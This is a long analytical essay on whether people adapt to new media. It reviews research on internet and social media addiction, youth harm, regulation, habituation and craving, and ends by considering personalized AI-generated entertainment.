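In March 1995 the New York psychiatrist Ivan Goldberg parodied the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual by announcing a support group for people with "Internet Addiction Disorder" and listing "official criteria" for diagnosing it. His message, reproduced in *Mensaje de Ivan Goldberg*, required three of seven signs within a year. One was spending a great deal of time on things like buying internet books and trying out new browsers. Harvard Magazine's *Cyberholics Anonymous* (1997) mentions another symptom, "voluntary or involuntary typing movements"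 away from the keyboard. But Goldberg also listed staying online longer than intended and failing to cut down, and many readers recognized themselves. Colleagues wrote back to confess, and hundreds of self-described addicts came forward.

In 1996 the psychologist Kimberly Young presented eight yes-or-no questions adapted from the criteria for pathological gambling, and counted anyone who answered yes to at least five as dependent on the internet. Of the 496 people whose answers she published in 1998, 396 met that threshold. This proportion doesn't show how common the problem was, because Young had advertised for keen internet users. Her 20-question Internet Addiction Test also came out in 1998, and researchers in many countries adopted it.

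An early article in the Canadian Medical Association Journal, *Internet addiction* (OReilly, 1996), reported the view that the condition caused the same social problems as established addictions. Nobody knew how many people had it. Maressa Hecht Orzack, who ran a clinic for computer addiction near Boston, used rates of alcoholism to guess that about 4% of the 20 million Americans then online, or 800,000 people, were addicted.

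### Why the estimates disagree

Thirty years of surveys have not produced an agreed rate of internet addiction. *Preventing Harmful Internet Use-Related Addiction Problems in Europe* cites a 2014 meta-analysis that put the rate at about 6% worldwide and 2.6% in northern and western Europe. *Prevalence of Internet Addiction and Gaming Disorders in Southeast Asia* estimates it at 20% in that region, with national figures from 4.9% in the Philippines to 44.7% in Thailand. It is hard to believe that internet addiction is really nine times as common in Thailand as in the Philippines.

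Much of the disagreement comes from researchers using different cut-offs for addiction. Young offered no cut-off based on clinical evidence, according to *Portuguese validation of the Internet Addiction Test*, so later researchers chose their own. For *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022) gave 573 British and 474 American adults a common test of social media addiction that rates how often a person has each of six symptoms, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some researchers count a symptom as present at a score of 3, others only at 4. Some require all six symptoms, others more than half. Depending on the rule, 1% to 15% of the British respondents and 0% to 11% of the Americans counted as addicted.

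Cheng and colleagues prefer the most lenient rule because it best matched the high-risk group that a statistical procedure found in the data. But the procedure sorted people by their answers to the same six questions, so it can't show that anyone in that group is ill.

The choice of respondents also affects the measured rate of internet addiction. Konkolÿ Thege, Woodin and colleagues (2015) point out in *Natural course of behavioral addictions* that students and members of online survey panels tend to report more excessive behavior than other people. The same answers can also describe different activities. When Young wrote her questions, someone who spent every evening online was probably in a chat room or a text-based game, but someone who gives the same answers today may be watching short videos or gambling. Researchers who pooled 113 studies published between 1996 and 2018 found that the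 measured rate had risen over time, but the early and late studies were hardly measuring the same activity. Neither the American manual nor the WHO's classification recognizes internet addiction in general as a disorder.

### Whether the condition lasts

Surveys taken at one time can't show whether people recover, and Wartberg and Lindenberg (2020) note in *Predictors of Spontaneous Remission of Problematic Internet Use in Adolescence* that few researchers have studied recovery. Konkolÿ Thege and colleagues had unusually good data for adults, from a study that surveyed 4,121 people in Ontario once a year for five years, starting in 2006, and lost very few of them. Each year, participants reported whether over-involvement in certain activities, including chatting online, had caused them significant problems in the past year.

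Over the five years, 144 people said that chatting had caused them problems. Of these, 106 (74%) said so in only one survey, and one person said so in all five. Twelve of the 106 first reported the problem in the last survey and so could not report it again, but leaving them out lowers the share only to 71%. The pattern for video games was almost the same. In an average year, only about 16% of those with a chatting problem had ever sought help, so most seem to have recovered on their own.

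This is some of the best evidence that people learn control, but it has weaknesses. The respondents were 46 years old on average, and the survey used a single question to identify who had a problem. Anyone who answered yes had to fill in another 21-item questionnaire, so some people may have learned to answer no the next year. Every activity also had its highest rate the first time the survey asked about it. The researchers suggest that taking the survey may have prompted people to change, which would be encouraging, but most internet users would not get that prompt. The researchers also did not check whether people who gave up one excessive habit took up another.

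Recovery also doesn't make a problem disappear from a population if new people keep developing it. In the first Ontario survey, 62 people had a problem with chatting. A year later the total was 43, but 30 of those were new cases. Recoveries outnumbered new cases, and the rate fell from 1.5% to 0.7% over the five years.

The balance between recoveries and new cases looks worse among students. *Predictive Effects of Sex, Age, Depression, and Problematic Behaviors* followed 500 college students for a year. Of those addicted to the internet at the start, 46.4% had recovered by the end, while 7.5% of the others had become addicted. If both rates continued, the addicted share, *p*, would settle where recoveries equal new cases. At that point 0.464*p* = 0.075(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 14%. Out of 1,000 students, about 139 would be addicted at any time, and each year about 65 would recover while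 65 others became addicted.

A steady addiction rate can mean either that the same people stay addicted or that some recover while others become addicted. *Internet Addiction Phenomenon in Early Adolescents in Hong Kong* found that 26.4% of pupils met the test's criterion in one year and 26.7% in the next. The researchers concluded that adolescent internet addiction is fairly stable and does not wear off. The rate among pupils may be stable, but those two percentages can't show whether addiction wears off in a particular child.

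The people who recover may be the ones who needed the least help. Among the 272 at-risk adolescents Wartberg and Lindenberg followed, those with less depression and more confidence in their abilities were more likely to recover within a year. Depression also predicted which of the college students became addicted.

### How much use people would rather avoid

Most people who regret their time online would never meet the criteria for a disorder. To measure this milder problem, economists distinguish habit formation, in which using something today makes a person want more of it later, from self-control problems, in which people plan to use less and then don't. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) tested for both in *Digital Addiction*.

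In 2020, economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and had them install an app that recorded their phone use. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. To test whether these were habit-forming, the economists offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. If social media were not habit-forming, they should have returned to their usual use as soon as the money stopped. Six weeks later, they were still using it for 12 minutes a day less than people who had not been offered the money.

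To test self-control, the economists gave another random group an optional tool for setting daily limits on each app. A person with no self-control problem would have had no reason to use it, but 89% of the group set limits. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and the effect did not wear off. People were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

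The economists used these results in a model of how people choose, and estimated that use would fall by 31%, or 48 minutes a day, if nobody had self-control problems. This is about twice the reduction from the limits, partly because weaker habits would lower use further. *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that the effect varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

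The 31% figure depends on the model, and it describes volunteers during the pandemic. The pandemic may matter less than expected, since a three-wave Hungarian study, *No Significant Changes in Addictive and Problematic Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found no significant change in problematic social media use. But the experiment included nobody under 18 and took place before short videos had spread to most platforms. Its participants also had help choosing their limits. Most phones now have similar tools, but few people use them, and most of the tools let the user dismiss a limit at once.

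Participants knew they had a problem, and many reduced it when given a good tool. But they kept underestimating how much they would use social media, even though most had used it for years. If experience alone taught people to control their use, such a large gap between plans and behavior should not have remained.

One reason may be that companies adapt too. They continually test and revise their designs, so a trick that helps a teenager cut back this year may not work next year. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, opened accounts as European teenagers on 17 of the largest platforms and found 583 instances of designs that prolong use, such as autoplay and infinite scrolling. Social media platforms had twice as many as the others. The paper also describes teenagers' countermeasures, such as burying apps in folders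 or giving friends their passwords and asking to be locked out. About 40% of teenagers say they wish they spent less time on devices and social media.

Talk of addiction may itself make control harder. The psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found that adult Instagram users tend to overestimate how addicted they are. In research summarized by Nature Asia (2025), they suggest that news coverage encourages this mistake, and they link the addiction label to users blaming both themselves and the platform more. If so, alarm about a medium can slow adaptation to it. This doesn't explain away the results of Allcott and colleagues, who measured what people did with limits and money rather than relying on how people described themselves.

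### Whether people are cutting back

In October 2025 John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued that social media had passed its peak, based on surveys by the research company GWI of about 250,000 adults in more than 50 countries. Average use peaked in 2022 and had fallen by almost 10% by the end of 2024, to 2 hours and 20 minutes a day. Use fell most among teenagers and people in their twenties, who had been the heaviest users, but kept rising in North America.

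That would support the adaptation argument, because no earlier medium in this history lost its young audience before another screen replaced it. But the figures come from people's own estimates of their time, and more recent data on particular apps are mixed. EconoTimes' *X user time rises nearly 40% since January, newsletter finds* (2026) reports figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from the data company SensorTower. In the United States, time on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok stayed broadly steady during 2026, while it fell by about 10% on Reddit and rose by nearly 40% on X. Elsewhere, time on TikTok, YouTube and Reddit declined, while time on Instagram and X grew.

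Andreessen Horowitz, which helped finance Elon Musk's purchase of X, could not explain the jump on the platform and said the data might be faulty. Without X, the American figures suggest a plateau at a high level, and those from abroad are consistent with a modest decline. Neither set shows what people did with any time they saved, and some may have switched from TikTok to a chatbot.

### Whether social media harms the young

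The dispute over harm is mainly about teenagers. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 355,000 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of versions of the analysis because technology use and well-being can be defined in many reasonable ways. Teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but differences in use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

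This is a correlation of only about 0.06, but real harm to a minority can produce a correlation that small. Suppose a tenth of teenagers use social media heavily, that this makes them worse off by a fifth of a standard deviation, and that the rest are unharmed. Heavy use would then account for about 0.36% of the variation (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2²). The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that screens are ruining most heavy users, but it is compatible with moderate harm to one teenager in ten. It is also compatible with no harm, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

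The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt make the best-known case for harm. They point to the rise in depression and self-harm among American teenagers, especially girls, which began in the early 2010s as smartphones and social media became nearly universal. They object that Orben and Przybylski lumped social media together with television and games, and that the association is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt adds that social media changed childhood even for those who stayed off it, because their friends were online. Comparing heavy users with light users can't detect this harm, just as comparing towns with and without television couldn't detect a change in national politics. This is a good objection to the reassuring studies, but it isn't evidence of harm. The trend isn't enough to show that social media was the cause, because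 many other things also changed in the early 2010s.

Facebook's early history offers a better test, because the site opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. Using much the same method that economists had applied to television, Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared students before and after Facebook reached their college and found that their mental health got worse. Since most of a campus joined at about the same time, the comparison also captures some of the effect on students' social life that worries Haidt. But the students were adults, and Facebook at that time had little in common with TikTok.

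In other experiments, researchers have paid people to stop using social media. Allcott and colleagues report that four weeks without Facebook improved adults' well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In a later experiment, five additional weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations. The payments to cut back in *Digital Addiction* also raised well-being by 0.09, mostly because people concentrated better, but had no significant effect on happiness, depression or anxiety.

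People who gave up Facebook for four weeks could compare life with and without it, which contented users usually can't do. Many of them used it less after the experiment. But nearly all their friends had stayed on Facebook throughout, so the experiment can't show what would happen if everyone left. Allcott and colleagues cite research in which users valued a platform when they judged it on its own, but the overall benefit turned negative once the researchers counted the platform's effect on non-users. Some people may stay only because everyone else does, which is also a reason to want a shared curfew.

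The evidence so far points to small average harm to adults over weeks. The effect on children over years, which worries Haidt and many parents, remains unsettled, partly because research is slow. Orben has become more critical of technology companies since she described the cycle of panics. In a *Science* paper summarized by the University of Cambridge, she and J. Nathan Matias argue that these companies leave safety research to outside scientists, obstruct their access to data, and then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to regulate them. Products also change so quickly that a study may be out of date before it is finished. Orben and Matias want governments to start testing remedies on less evidence, and to require even less when a company obstructs research.

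### Age limits, addictive design and the first verdict

Governments have acted before researchers have settled the question. Australia passed a law in 2024, in effect since December 2025, that bars children under 16 from major platforms. New York's narrower SAFE for Kids Act prohibits platforms from showing under-18s an algorithmic feed without a parent's consent. In 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. A preliminary finding allows the company to respond before a final decision.

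Allcott and colleagues are doubtful about a complete ban for children. A ban is hard to enforce and may push children toward less regulated sites, and nobody knows whether they are better off with no social media than with unregulated social media. Design restrictions at least address what keeps people scrolling, but regulators then have to distinguish addictive features from merely enjoyable ones, since both increase the time people spend. Allcott and colleagues suggest asking what people would choose in advance. For example, people would want to allow time for a good series they were looking forward to, but would want to switch off autoplay if they regretted it.

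Phone rules in schools have the best evidence behind them. By May 2026 at least 37 American states restricted pupils' phone use at school, and several studies comparing schools with and without restrictions suggest that the restrictions can improve well-being or grades. More than 145,000 American families have also signed a pledge, Wait Until 8th, to delay a child's first smartphone until the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same grade have signed, so that no child is the only one without a phone.

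Allcott and colleagues report that in March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million to a plaintiff known as K.G.M. This was the first social media addiction case to reach trial, and thousands more are pending. Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers in the wider litigation openly model their approach on the campaign against tobacco, and objects that social media addiction is not a recognized clinical condition.

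A verdict is weak evidence about a whole population, so it doesn't establish that this panic, unlike earlier ones, was justified. A civil jury decides whether a claim about one person is more likely true than not, and jurors read the same alarming news as everyone else. Legislators restricted comic books in the 1950s, but few people now take that as evidence that comics were dangerous. When California had to justify its law on video games, the Supreme Court applied a much higher standard than a civil jury does, and the state lost.

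On the other hand, lawyers in a trial can compel a company to produce internal documents, and researchers usually can't. The jury also had to judge how two companies had designed their products, which is a more specific question than whether social media is bad for the young. The companies could have been negligent even if much of the public alarm is exaggerated, including the claim that a whole generation is addicted. The experiments on limits support a claim closer to the jury's, that many people use these products for longer than they would choose to.

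If the verdict leads to safer products, it will be a clear but slow case of institutions adjusting. Facebook opened in 2004, so the first users were in their forties by the time a jury ruled on whether such a platform was negligently designed.

| Sense | Internet and social media |
|---|---|
| Alarm fades | No. Worry about the internet in general has turned into worry about social media, and Americans' opinion of the apps has worsened |
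| Use levels off or falls | Possibly. Surveys in many countries suggest a peak in 2022, but American use of the largest apps held steady in 2026, and people may have moved to other screens |
| No lasting harm appears | Small average harm to adults over weeks. Effects on children over several years remain unsettled |
| People learn control | Partly. Many people with serious problems recover without treatment, but others replace them, and ordinary users still overshoot their own plans |
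| Institutions adjust | Yes in rules and lawsuits, mostly since 2024. Apart from school phone rules, there is little evidence yet that they reduce harm |

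## Habituation, satiation and craving

The third premise of the adaptation argument is that whatever made people adapt to earlier media will work again. The causes suggested so far mostly depend on circumstances, such as novels becoming respectable, television replacing radio drama, and schools restricting phones. Boredom depends on circumstances much less. If people tire of anything once they have had enough of it, they should also tire of what an AI model makes for them, even without laws or education.

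### The criteria for habituation

Habituation is the simplest relative of boredom. In *Habituation as optimal filtering*, Gershman (2024) calls it arguably the most ancient form of learning. Even organisms without brains habituate. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond creature, contracts when touched, but after enough harmless touches it stops contracting and goes back to feeding.

Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer drew up the first list of habituation's characteristics in 1966. Specialists met in 2007 to revise it, and Rankin and colleagues (2009), in *Habituation revisited*, made substantial changes to only a few entries and added one on long-term effects. The revised list has ten:

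1. The response weakens with repetition until it levels off.
2. It recovers at least partly if the stimulus stops for a while.
3. After several rounds of repetition and recovery, it weakens faster or further.
4. More frequent stimulation weakens it faster, and it then recovers faster.
5. Weak stimuli lose their effect sooner than strong ones, and very strong ones may never lose it.
6. The weakening is partly specific to the stimulus.
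7. A different stimulus can restore the response to the original one.
8. That restoring effect itself wears off with repetition.
9. Repetition can go on having effects after the response has levelled off, for instance by delaying recovery.
10. Some effects last for hours, days or weeks.

Specificity and recovery matter most for entertainment. Specificity is a matter of degree, because habituation to one stimulus usually carries over in part to similar ones, which psychologists call generalization. In Gershman's mathematical model, generalization is weaker the less alike the stimuli are.

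The review *Habituation to pain* explains that the definition of habituation excludes sensory and muscular fatigue. Researchers can check for fatigue by testing whether the decline in response is specific to the repeated stimulus. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) describes rats that poked their snouts into a hole to switch on a light. The light was their only reward, and they poked less and less as the session went on. After half an hour, the researchers moved the light from the front of the cage to the back, and the rats poked more again, which they would not have done if tired muscles had caused the decline.

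People behave similarly. In another experiment that Lloyd and colleagues describe, participants clicked a mouse for snacks, pictures or messages such as "good job". Once their clicking had dropped to less than a third of its initial rate, the researchers changed something, such as the type of reward or the color of the screen. Of the participants who got a change, 89% sped up.

Lloyd and colleagues think that all rewards habituate, but that sights, sounds and praise do so much faster than food does for a hungry animal. This favors the adaptation argument, since entertainment consists largely of sights and sounds. But their experiments also show that habituation is easy to undo. Rats poked more when a light came on only about once every six minutes than when it came on after every poke. If people respond the same way, a feed with an occasional delightful video could hold their interest longer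 than one in which every video is good.

### Other ways of getting used to something

"Getting used to" something can refer to several other processes, which affect use differently.

| Process | What changes | Likely effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | The response to a repeated stimulus weakens | Falls until there is a break or a change |
| Sensory fatigue | The eyes or ears tire, whatever the stimulus | Stops for a rest |
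| Satiation | Enjoyment drops as a person has more of the same thing | Falls, or moves to something else |
| Hedonic adaptation | A change in circumstances, such as a raise, gradually stops affecting happiness | None in particular |
| Tolerance | The same amount has less effect | May rise |
| Learned self-control | A person gets better at keeping to a plan | Approaches what the person intended |

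Researchers disagree about how to distinguish habituation from satiation. Redden's *Desire over Time* (2015) treats habituation as one example of satiation, while Lloyd and colleagues mention an argument that tiring of a particular food is a special case of habituation. Experimenters usually measure habituation by counting responses and satiation by asking people how much they are enjoying themselves.

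Satiation also seems to depend partly on a sense of having already had a lot of something, not just on a full stomach. Redden points out that people can tire of a food within a couple of minutes, long before they digest it, and that people with amnesia satiate less because they don't remember their last meal. People can have the same sense about a song or a photograph as easily as about food.

Tolerance is the most serious problem for the adaptation argument, because it means that a weakening response is not enough to predict that use will fall. *Investigating mood-modification, withdrawal, and sensitization in compulsive sexual behaviour* quotes the American Psychiatric Association's definition of tolerance, which covers both a weaker effect from the same amount and a need for much more to get the same effect. Someone who needs two hours of videos to get the lift that one hour used to give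 is responding less to each hour but watching twice as much.

### Commercial breaks and bison

In *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) found that students liked a sitcom more when commercials interrupted it. They showed 87 students an episode of *Taxi*, either with its original commercials or without them. The students then compared it with a similar sitcom, *Happy Days*, on a scale from −5 to +5, where positive numbers favored *Taxi*. The average rating was 0.92 among students who saw the commercials and −0.90 among those who didn't. A separate group of 74 students, who had only read about one version or the other, predicted the reverse.

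Nelson and colleagues think that enjoyment declines during a program and that a break lets it recover. But viewers may have enjoyed the sitcom *Taxi* more with commercials only because it looked good next to an ad for a jewelry store. To test this, the researchers interrupted a cartoon with a commercial that people liked at least as much as the cartoon, and the break still made the cartoon more enjoyable.

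In another experiment, 140 students saw a three-minute film about ducks and the same two commercials. When the commercials came before and after the film, their enjoyment fell from 4.06 in the first half to 3.53 in the second, on a 9-point scale. When the commercials interrupted the film, enjoyment fell from 4.14 to 3.94, which could be due to chance.

The experiment most like a modern feed, which switches subjects every few seconds, had no commercials. Students watched two short nature films, one about bison and one about deserts. Some watched the films one after the other, and their enjoyment fell from 5.28 in the first half of the session to 4.48 in the second. Others watched the first half of each film and then the second half of each, and their enjoyment was 5.28 in the first half of the session and 5.41 in the second. Switching between subjects kept enjoyment from falling, as a commercial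 break did.

Breaks did not always help. Viewers over 35 liked the cartoon slightly less when it had a commercial in it. Interruptions did not improve ratings of a fast-paced Bollywood dance number, which people had barely tired of in an earlier test, but they raised the rating of a calmer one from 3.41 to 5.35. This fits the explanation that breaks help by restoring enjoyment viewers have lost.

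The size of the effect is uncertain. Most of the experiments had 100 to 150 viewers, used clips of a few minutes, and produced some results that only narrowly reached statistical significance. They also measured how much people enjoyed a program, which may not predict how long they would keep watching.

### What variety does to boredom

A break helps only if it is long enough for people to recover, and the time they need varies widely. Redden mentions a study in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it. But people who had heard the chorus of their favorite song 20 times seemed to have recovered little even three weeks later.

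Galak, Redden and Kruger (2009) reported the chorus experiment in *Variety Amnesia*. They found that people recovered from satiation faster if they recalled other things of the same kind they had consumed. Someone sick of a song, for example, could think of other songs they had heard. People seldom did this unprompted, although it would have made the song more enjoyable.

How people classify an experience also affects how soon they tire of it. In one experiment in *Reducing Satiation* (2008), Redden gave everyone the same assortment of jelly beans but described them either by flavor, such as cherry or orange, or only as jelly beans. People who thought about the flavors tired of the candy more slowly. *When Promoting Similarity Slows Satiation* (2018) reports five studies in which looking for similarities among pieces of music, works of art or foods could also slow satiation. The proposed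 explanation is that people who see the items as one collection notice how varied it is. How much satiation carries over from one item to another therefore depends on what a person pays attention to, as well as on how much the items have in common.

Pace also affects how much people want variety. In *Is variety the spice of life?*, Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011) found in three experiments that people preferred variety to repeats of something they liked better when they consumed things without a pause, but when the pace was slower, people preferred the repeats. Variety is thus most valuable to people who don't pause, and it can encourage them to keep going. In a study Redden cites, people ate over 40% more at a four-course meal when the courses varied.

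### How long novelty can hold off boredom

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on generalization. Suppose each exposure to an item has 80% of the appeal of the one before. The appeal of the *e*th effective exposure is then 0.8^(*e* − 1), which is 100% for the first and 80% for the second.

Now suppose boredom with one item carries over only partly to the next, so that each new item counts as a fraction *g* of a repeat. After *n* items, *e* = 1 + *g*(*n* − 1). When *g* is 1, a new item is as stale as a repeat, and when *g* is 0, every item is completely fresh.

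| What the person watches | *g* | Effective exposures | Appeal of the last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item, ten times | 1 | 10 | 13% |
| Ten new items | 0.5 | 5.5 | 37% |
| Ten new items | 0.1 | 1.9 | 82% |
| A hundred new items | 0.1 | 10.9 | 11% |

When carry-over is small, appeal falls less over ten new items than it would after a single repeat. But after a hundred new items, the viewer is about as bored as someone who has watched one item ten times. If the carry-over, *g*, were 0.01, the same decline would take about a thousand items. Novelty therefore delays habituation, but prevents it only if nothing carries over.

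This calculation leaves out recovery, so it supports the adaptation argument less than it seems to, even though AI-made videos surely have something in common. Suppose that *g* is 0.1, that a person watches ten new videos a day, and that a night's sleep removes half of the accumulated boredom. Appeal then settles at 80% for the first video of the day and about 65% for the tenth, and falls no further if the person keeps up the routine. At a hundred videos a day, it would settle at about 11% for the first and 1% for the last, so most people would presumably watch fewer.

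On these assumptions, boredom limits how much people watch in a day but never makes them give up watching. American television viewing roughly fits this pattern, since it levelled off early in one town but stayed high for decades. That doesn't prove boredom caused the levelling off, because people also had to work and sleep.

The calculation also assumes that the items are equally good. If the medium keeps improving, as video games apparently did, its appeal can rise even as people get used to it. Nobody seems to have measured *g* for AI-made entertainment, and *g* probably differs between a stream of similar videos and conversations on any subject the user likes.

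### Wanting something without enjoying it more

Boredom reduces use only if people stop doing what they no longer enjoy. The neuroscientists Robinson and Berridge argue in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024) that people may not stop, because the brain produces pleasure and desire in different ways. They use "liking" for the pleasure of an experience and "wanting", in quotation marks, for the pull toward it. A reminder can trigger this pull, and a person may not notice it.

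The distinction came from experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger that most researchers in the 1980s believed caused pleasure. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain. These rats never ate or drank of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no more pleasure in it.

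Robinson and Berridge combined this finding with another, that repeated doses of a drug can make the dopamine system respond more strongly. This effect, called sensitization, is the reverse of habituation. It develops in vulnerable individuals, especially when doses are spaced out, and can last for years after drug use stops. If dopamine drives "wanting" and the system becomes more reactive, cues for the drug will trigger increasingly strong desire, whether or not the drug still gives pleasure. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

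Some researchers, such as George Koob, still defend an older theory that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape the misery of withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge reply that many people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Other critics of their account say that people with addictions make choices like everyone else and can often resist when they have a reason to. Robinson and Berridge accept that people can resist a craving many times, but point out that one failure may be enough for a relapse. For example, someone who resists 99% of temptations and faces 20 a day has about a 24% chance of getting through a week without giving in (0.99^140). A similar calculation could apply to someone trying to give up an app, because most people carry their phones everywhere and the phone is a reminder of the app.

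It is much less certain that entertainment can cause sensitization. Robinson and Berridge designed their theory for drugs, which act on the brain directly. They now believe that some people may become sensitized without drugs, because compulsive gamblers, among others, show unusually strong brain responses to reminders of what they crave. But brain scans can't show whether gambling changed these people's brains or whether people with reactive brains were more likely to become gamblers.

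Patients with Parkinson's disease provide clearer evidence about cause. Up to 45% of those who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping or internet use. This shows that an overstimulated dopamine system can drive a person toward ordinary pastimes, but because the drugs cause the overstimulation, it doesn't show that a pastime can do so.

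Surveys find a similar pattern outside the clinic. *Solving the Global Opioid Crisis* describes a study in which File and colleagues asked 749 people about four kinds of substance and ten kinds of behavior, including gaming. People with more severe problems reported more wanting but about the same liking. The study compared different people, so it can't show that wanting grew in any of them. A later trial of relationship-seeking AI followed the same users for four weeks.

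Uncertainty can also make a reward more attractive. Rats are more attracted to a signal that precedes food half the time than to one that always does. Robinson and Berridge apply this to gambling. It might also apply to a feed, or to a program that produces a new picture or story at each press of a button, because the next result could be dull or wonderful.

The theory is compatible with most users being fine. Only 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain develop problems with them. Many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. Entertainment is presumably less addictive than heroin. But the theory gives a reason why the heaviest users might be the last to benefit from boredom.

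### Habits and the effect of past use

People can also repeat an action without much desire for it. Robinson and Berridge quote a story from the psychologist Edwin Guthrie, who told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid a cigarette. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking at that moment. Guthrie had so often lit a cigarette after eating that he did it without noticing.

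Robinson and Berridge doubt that habit can explain drug addiction, because addicts have to find money and dealers, which takes planning. This is a good objection for heroin, but opening an app takes no planning. Someone who reaches for a phone in every queue may keep doing so long after the videos have become boring, because standing in a queue triggers the habit.

Economists' models of habit formation do not require such a trigger. The best-known is Becker and Murphy's, in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In a simple version, a person's well-being depends on today's use, *c*, and on a stock of past use, *S*. Each day a fraction *d* of the stock wears away and that day's use is added, so tomorrow's stock is (1 − *d*)*S* + *c*. Use becomes addictive if a larger stock makes another hour today more valuable, by enough to outweigh any later harm from that hour. In a harmful addiction,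 a larger stock also makes the person worse off overall, so they can be less happy than before and still have more reason to continue.

When the effect of past use is strong, small differences in use can grow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person's daily hours next week equal 1.2 times this week's hours, minus 0.4. Someone who watches two hours a day will stay there. Someone who starts at 2.1 hours will reach about 2.6 after ten weeks and keep rising. Someone who starts at 1.9 hours will fall to about 1.4 in the same time and eventually to zero. This is why Becker and Murphy expect people to end strong addictions by quitting abruptly. When past use has a weaker effect, a person's use returns to its usual level after a disturbance.

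Social media seems to fit the weaker case, at least for the average user. When Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people to cut back, most of the reduction in use disappeared within six weeks, whereas in the strong case it would have grown.

Becker and Murphy model addicts as rational, meaning that they foresee the effects of their habit and follow a consistent plan. The evidence for this is mixed. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* describes earlier tests of the model as "very fragile", but reports strong evidence that people smoke less after a tax increase is announced and before it takes effect. So smokers do look ahead, but they can take next month's price into account and still smoke more than they planned, just as people use social media more than they predict.

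Past use can make present use more valuable without doing harm. People who listen to a lot of opera often come to enjoy it more, and few of us would want them to get bored of it. The same might be true of someone who gets better at making up stories with an AI model. Growing use is a warning sign mainly when people wish they could cut back.

### Boredom with an item and boredom with a medium

People tire of individual items, such as a song they have played too often. Generative entertainment won't change that, so at least one mechanism of adaptation will almost certainly work again. But someone tired of one song usually puts on another. Regular players gradually lose interest in a particular game, as Zendle and colleagues found, yet Americans' total time on games and leisure computing has risen.

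People become bored with a medium only if their boredom extends to everything it offers and fades slowly. This may well happen with some kinds of generative entertainment, such as videos that all have the same look or a chatbot that keeps using the same phrases. Experiments with four-minute cartoons can't show whether it does. Researchers would need to follow users for months or years while fresh material remained available, and check that they had not switched to another AI product.

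Control is also distinct from enjoyment. A woman who loves a series may watch one episode and go to bed, while her brother keeps scrolling through a feed he stopped enjoying an hour ago. Someone who judged adaptation by enjoyment ratings would conclude that he has adapted and she hasn't, even though she has more control over when she stops.

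## What personalization and responsiveness add

How soon people tire of a medium depends partly on how much their boredom with one item carries over to the next. A company that picks or makes each item for the person watching may be able to limit that carry-over, which no novelist or broadcaster could do. The fourth premise of the adaptation argument is that generative entertainment resembles earlier media in the respects that matter. Whether that is true depends largely on how much personal, responsive content strengthens a medium's hold on people.

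### From a fixed work to content made on the spot

A novel or a radio serial ends, is the same for everyone and can't react to its audience. A feed changes some of this. Netflix's software arranges about 7,000 American titles differently for each subscriber. TikTok draws on far more videos than anyone could watch, so a feed that large never ends in practice, although someone with a narrow taste may run out of good videos. A feed can also react quickly, by choosing the next video based on how long the viewer stayed with the last one. But the software can only choose among existing works, most of which other people also watch.

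A generative model can make a video to suit one user, even if no suitable video already exists. In November 2026 the US patent office published an application from Google for a television channel that would do this. Yildirim (2026), in *Google Wants to Make AI TV Shows Starring You*, explains that the viewer would star in, say, a science fiction adventure, with their own face and voice. The genre, pacing and style would follow the shows that person watches most. The channel could produce a show even if the viewer had not asked for one, and could insert advertisements. The patent examiner rejected the application, but Google can amend it or appeal. Companies also often file for things they never build. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2026 that the company's apps would soon have an AI that could "generate great personalized content for you".

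In the last step, the model changes what it is making while the person watches or talks. Chatbots already do this with text. They adjust to what a person likes within seconds, whereas a filmmaker needs months to use what audiences liked.

| Step | Example | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed work | A novel | Nothing |
| A feed that selects from a stock | Netflix or TikTok | The end of the supply, for most people |
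| A model that generates for one user | Google's proposed channel | The need for someone to have made the item already, and the shared work |
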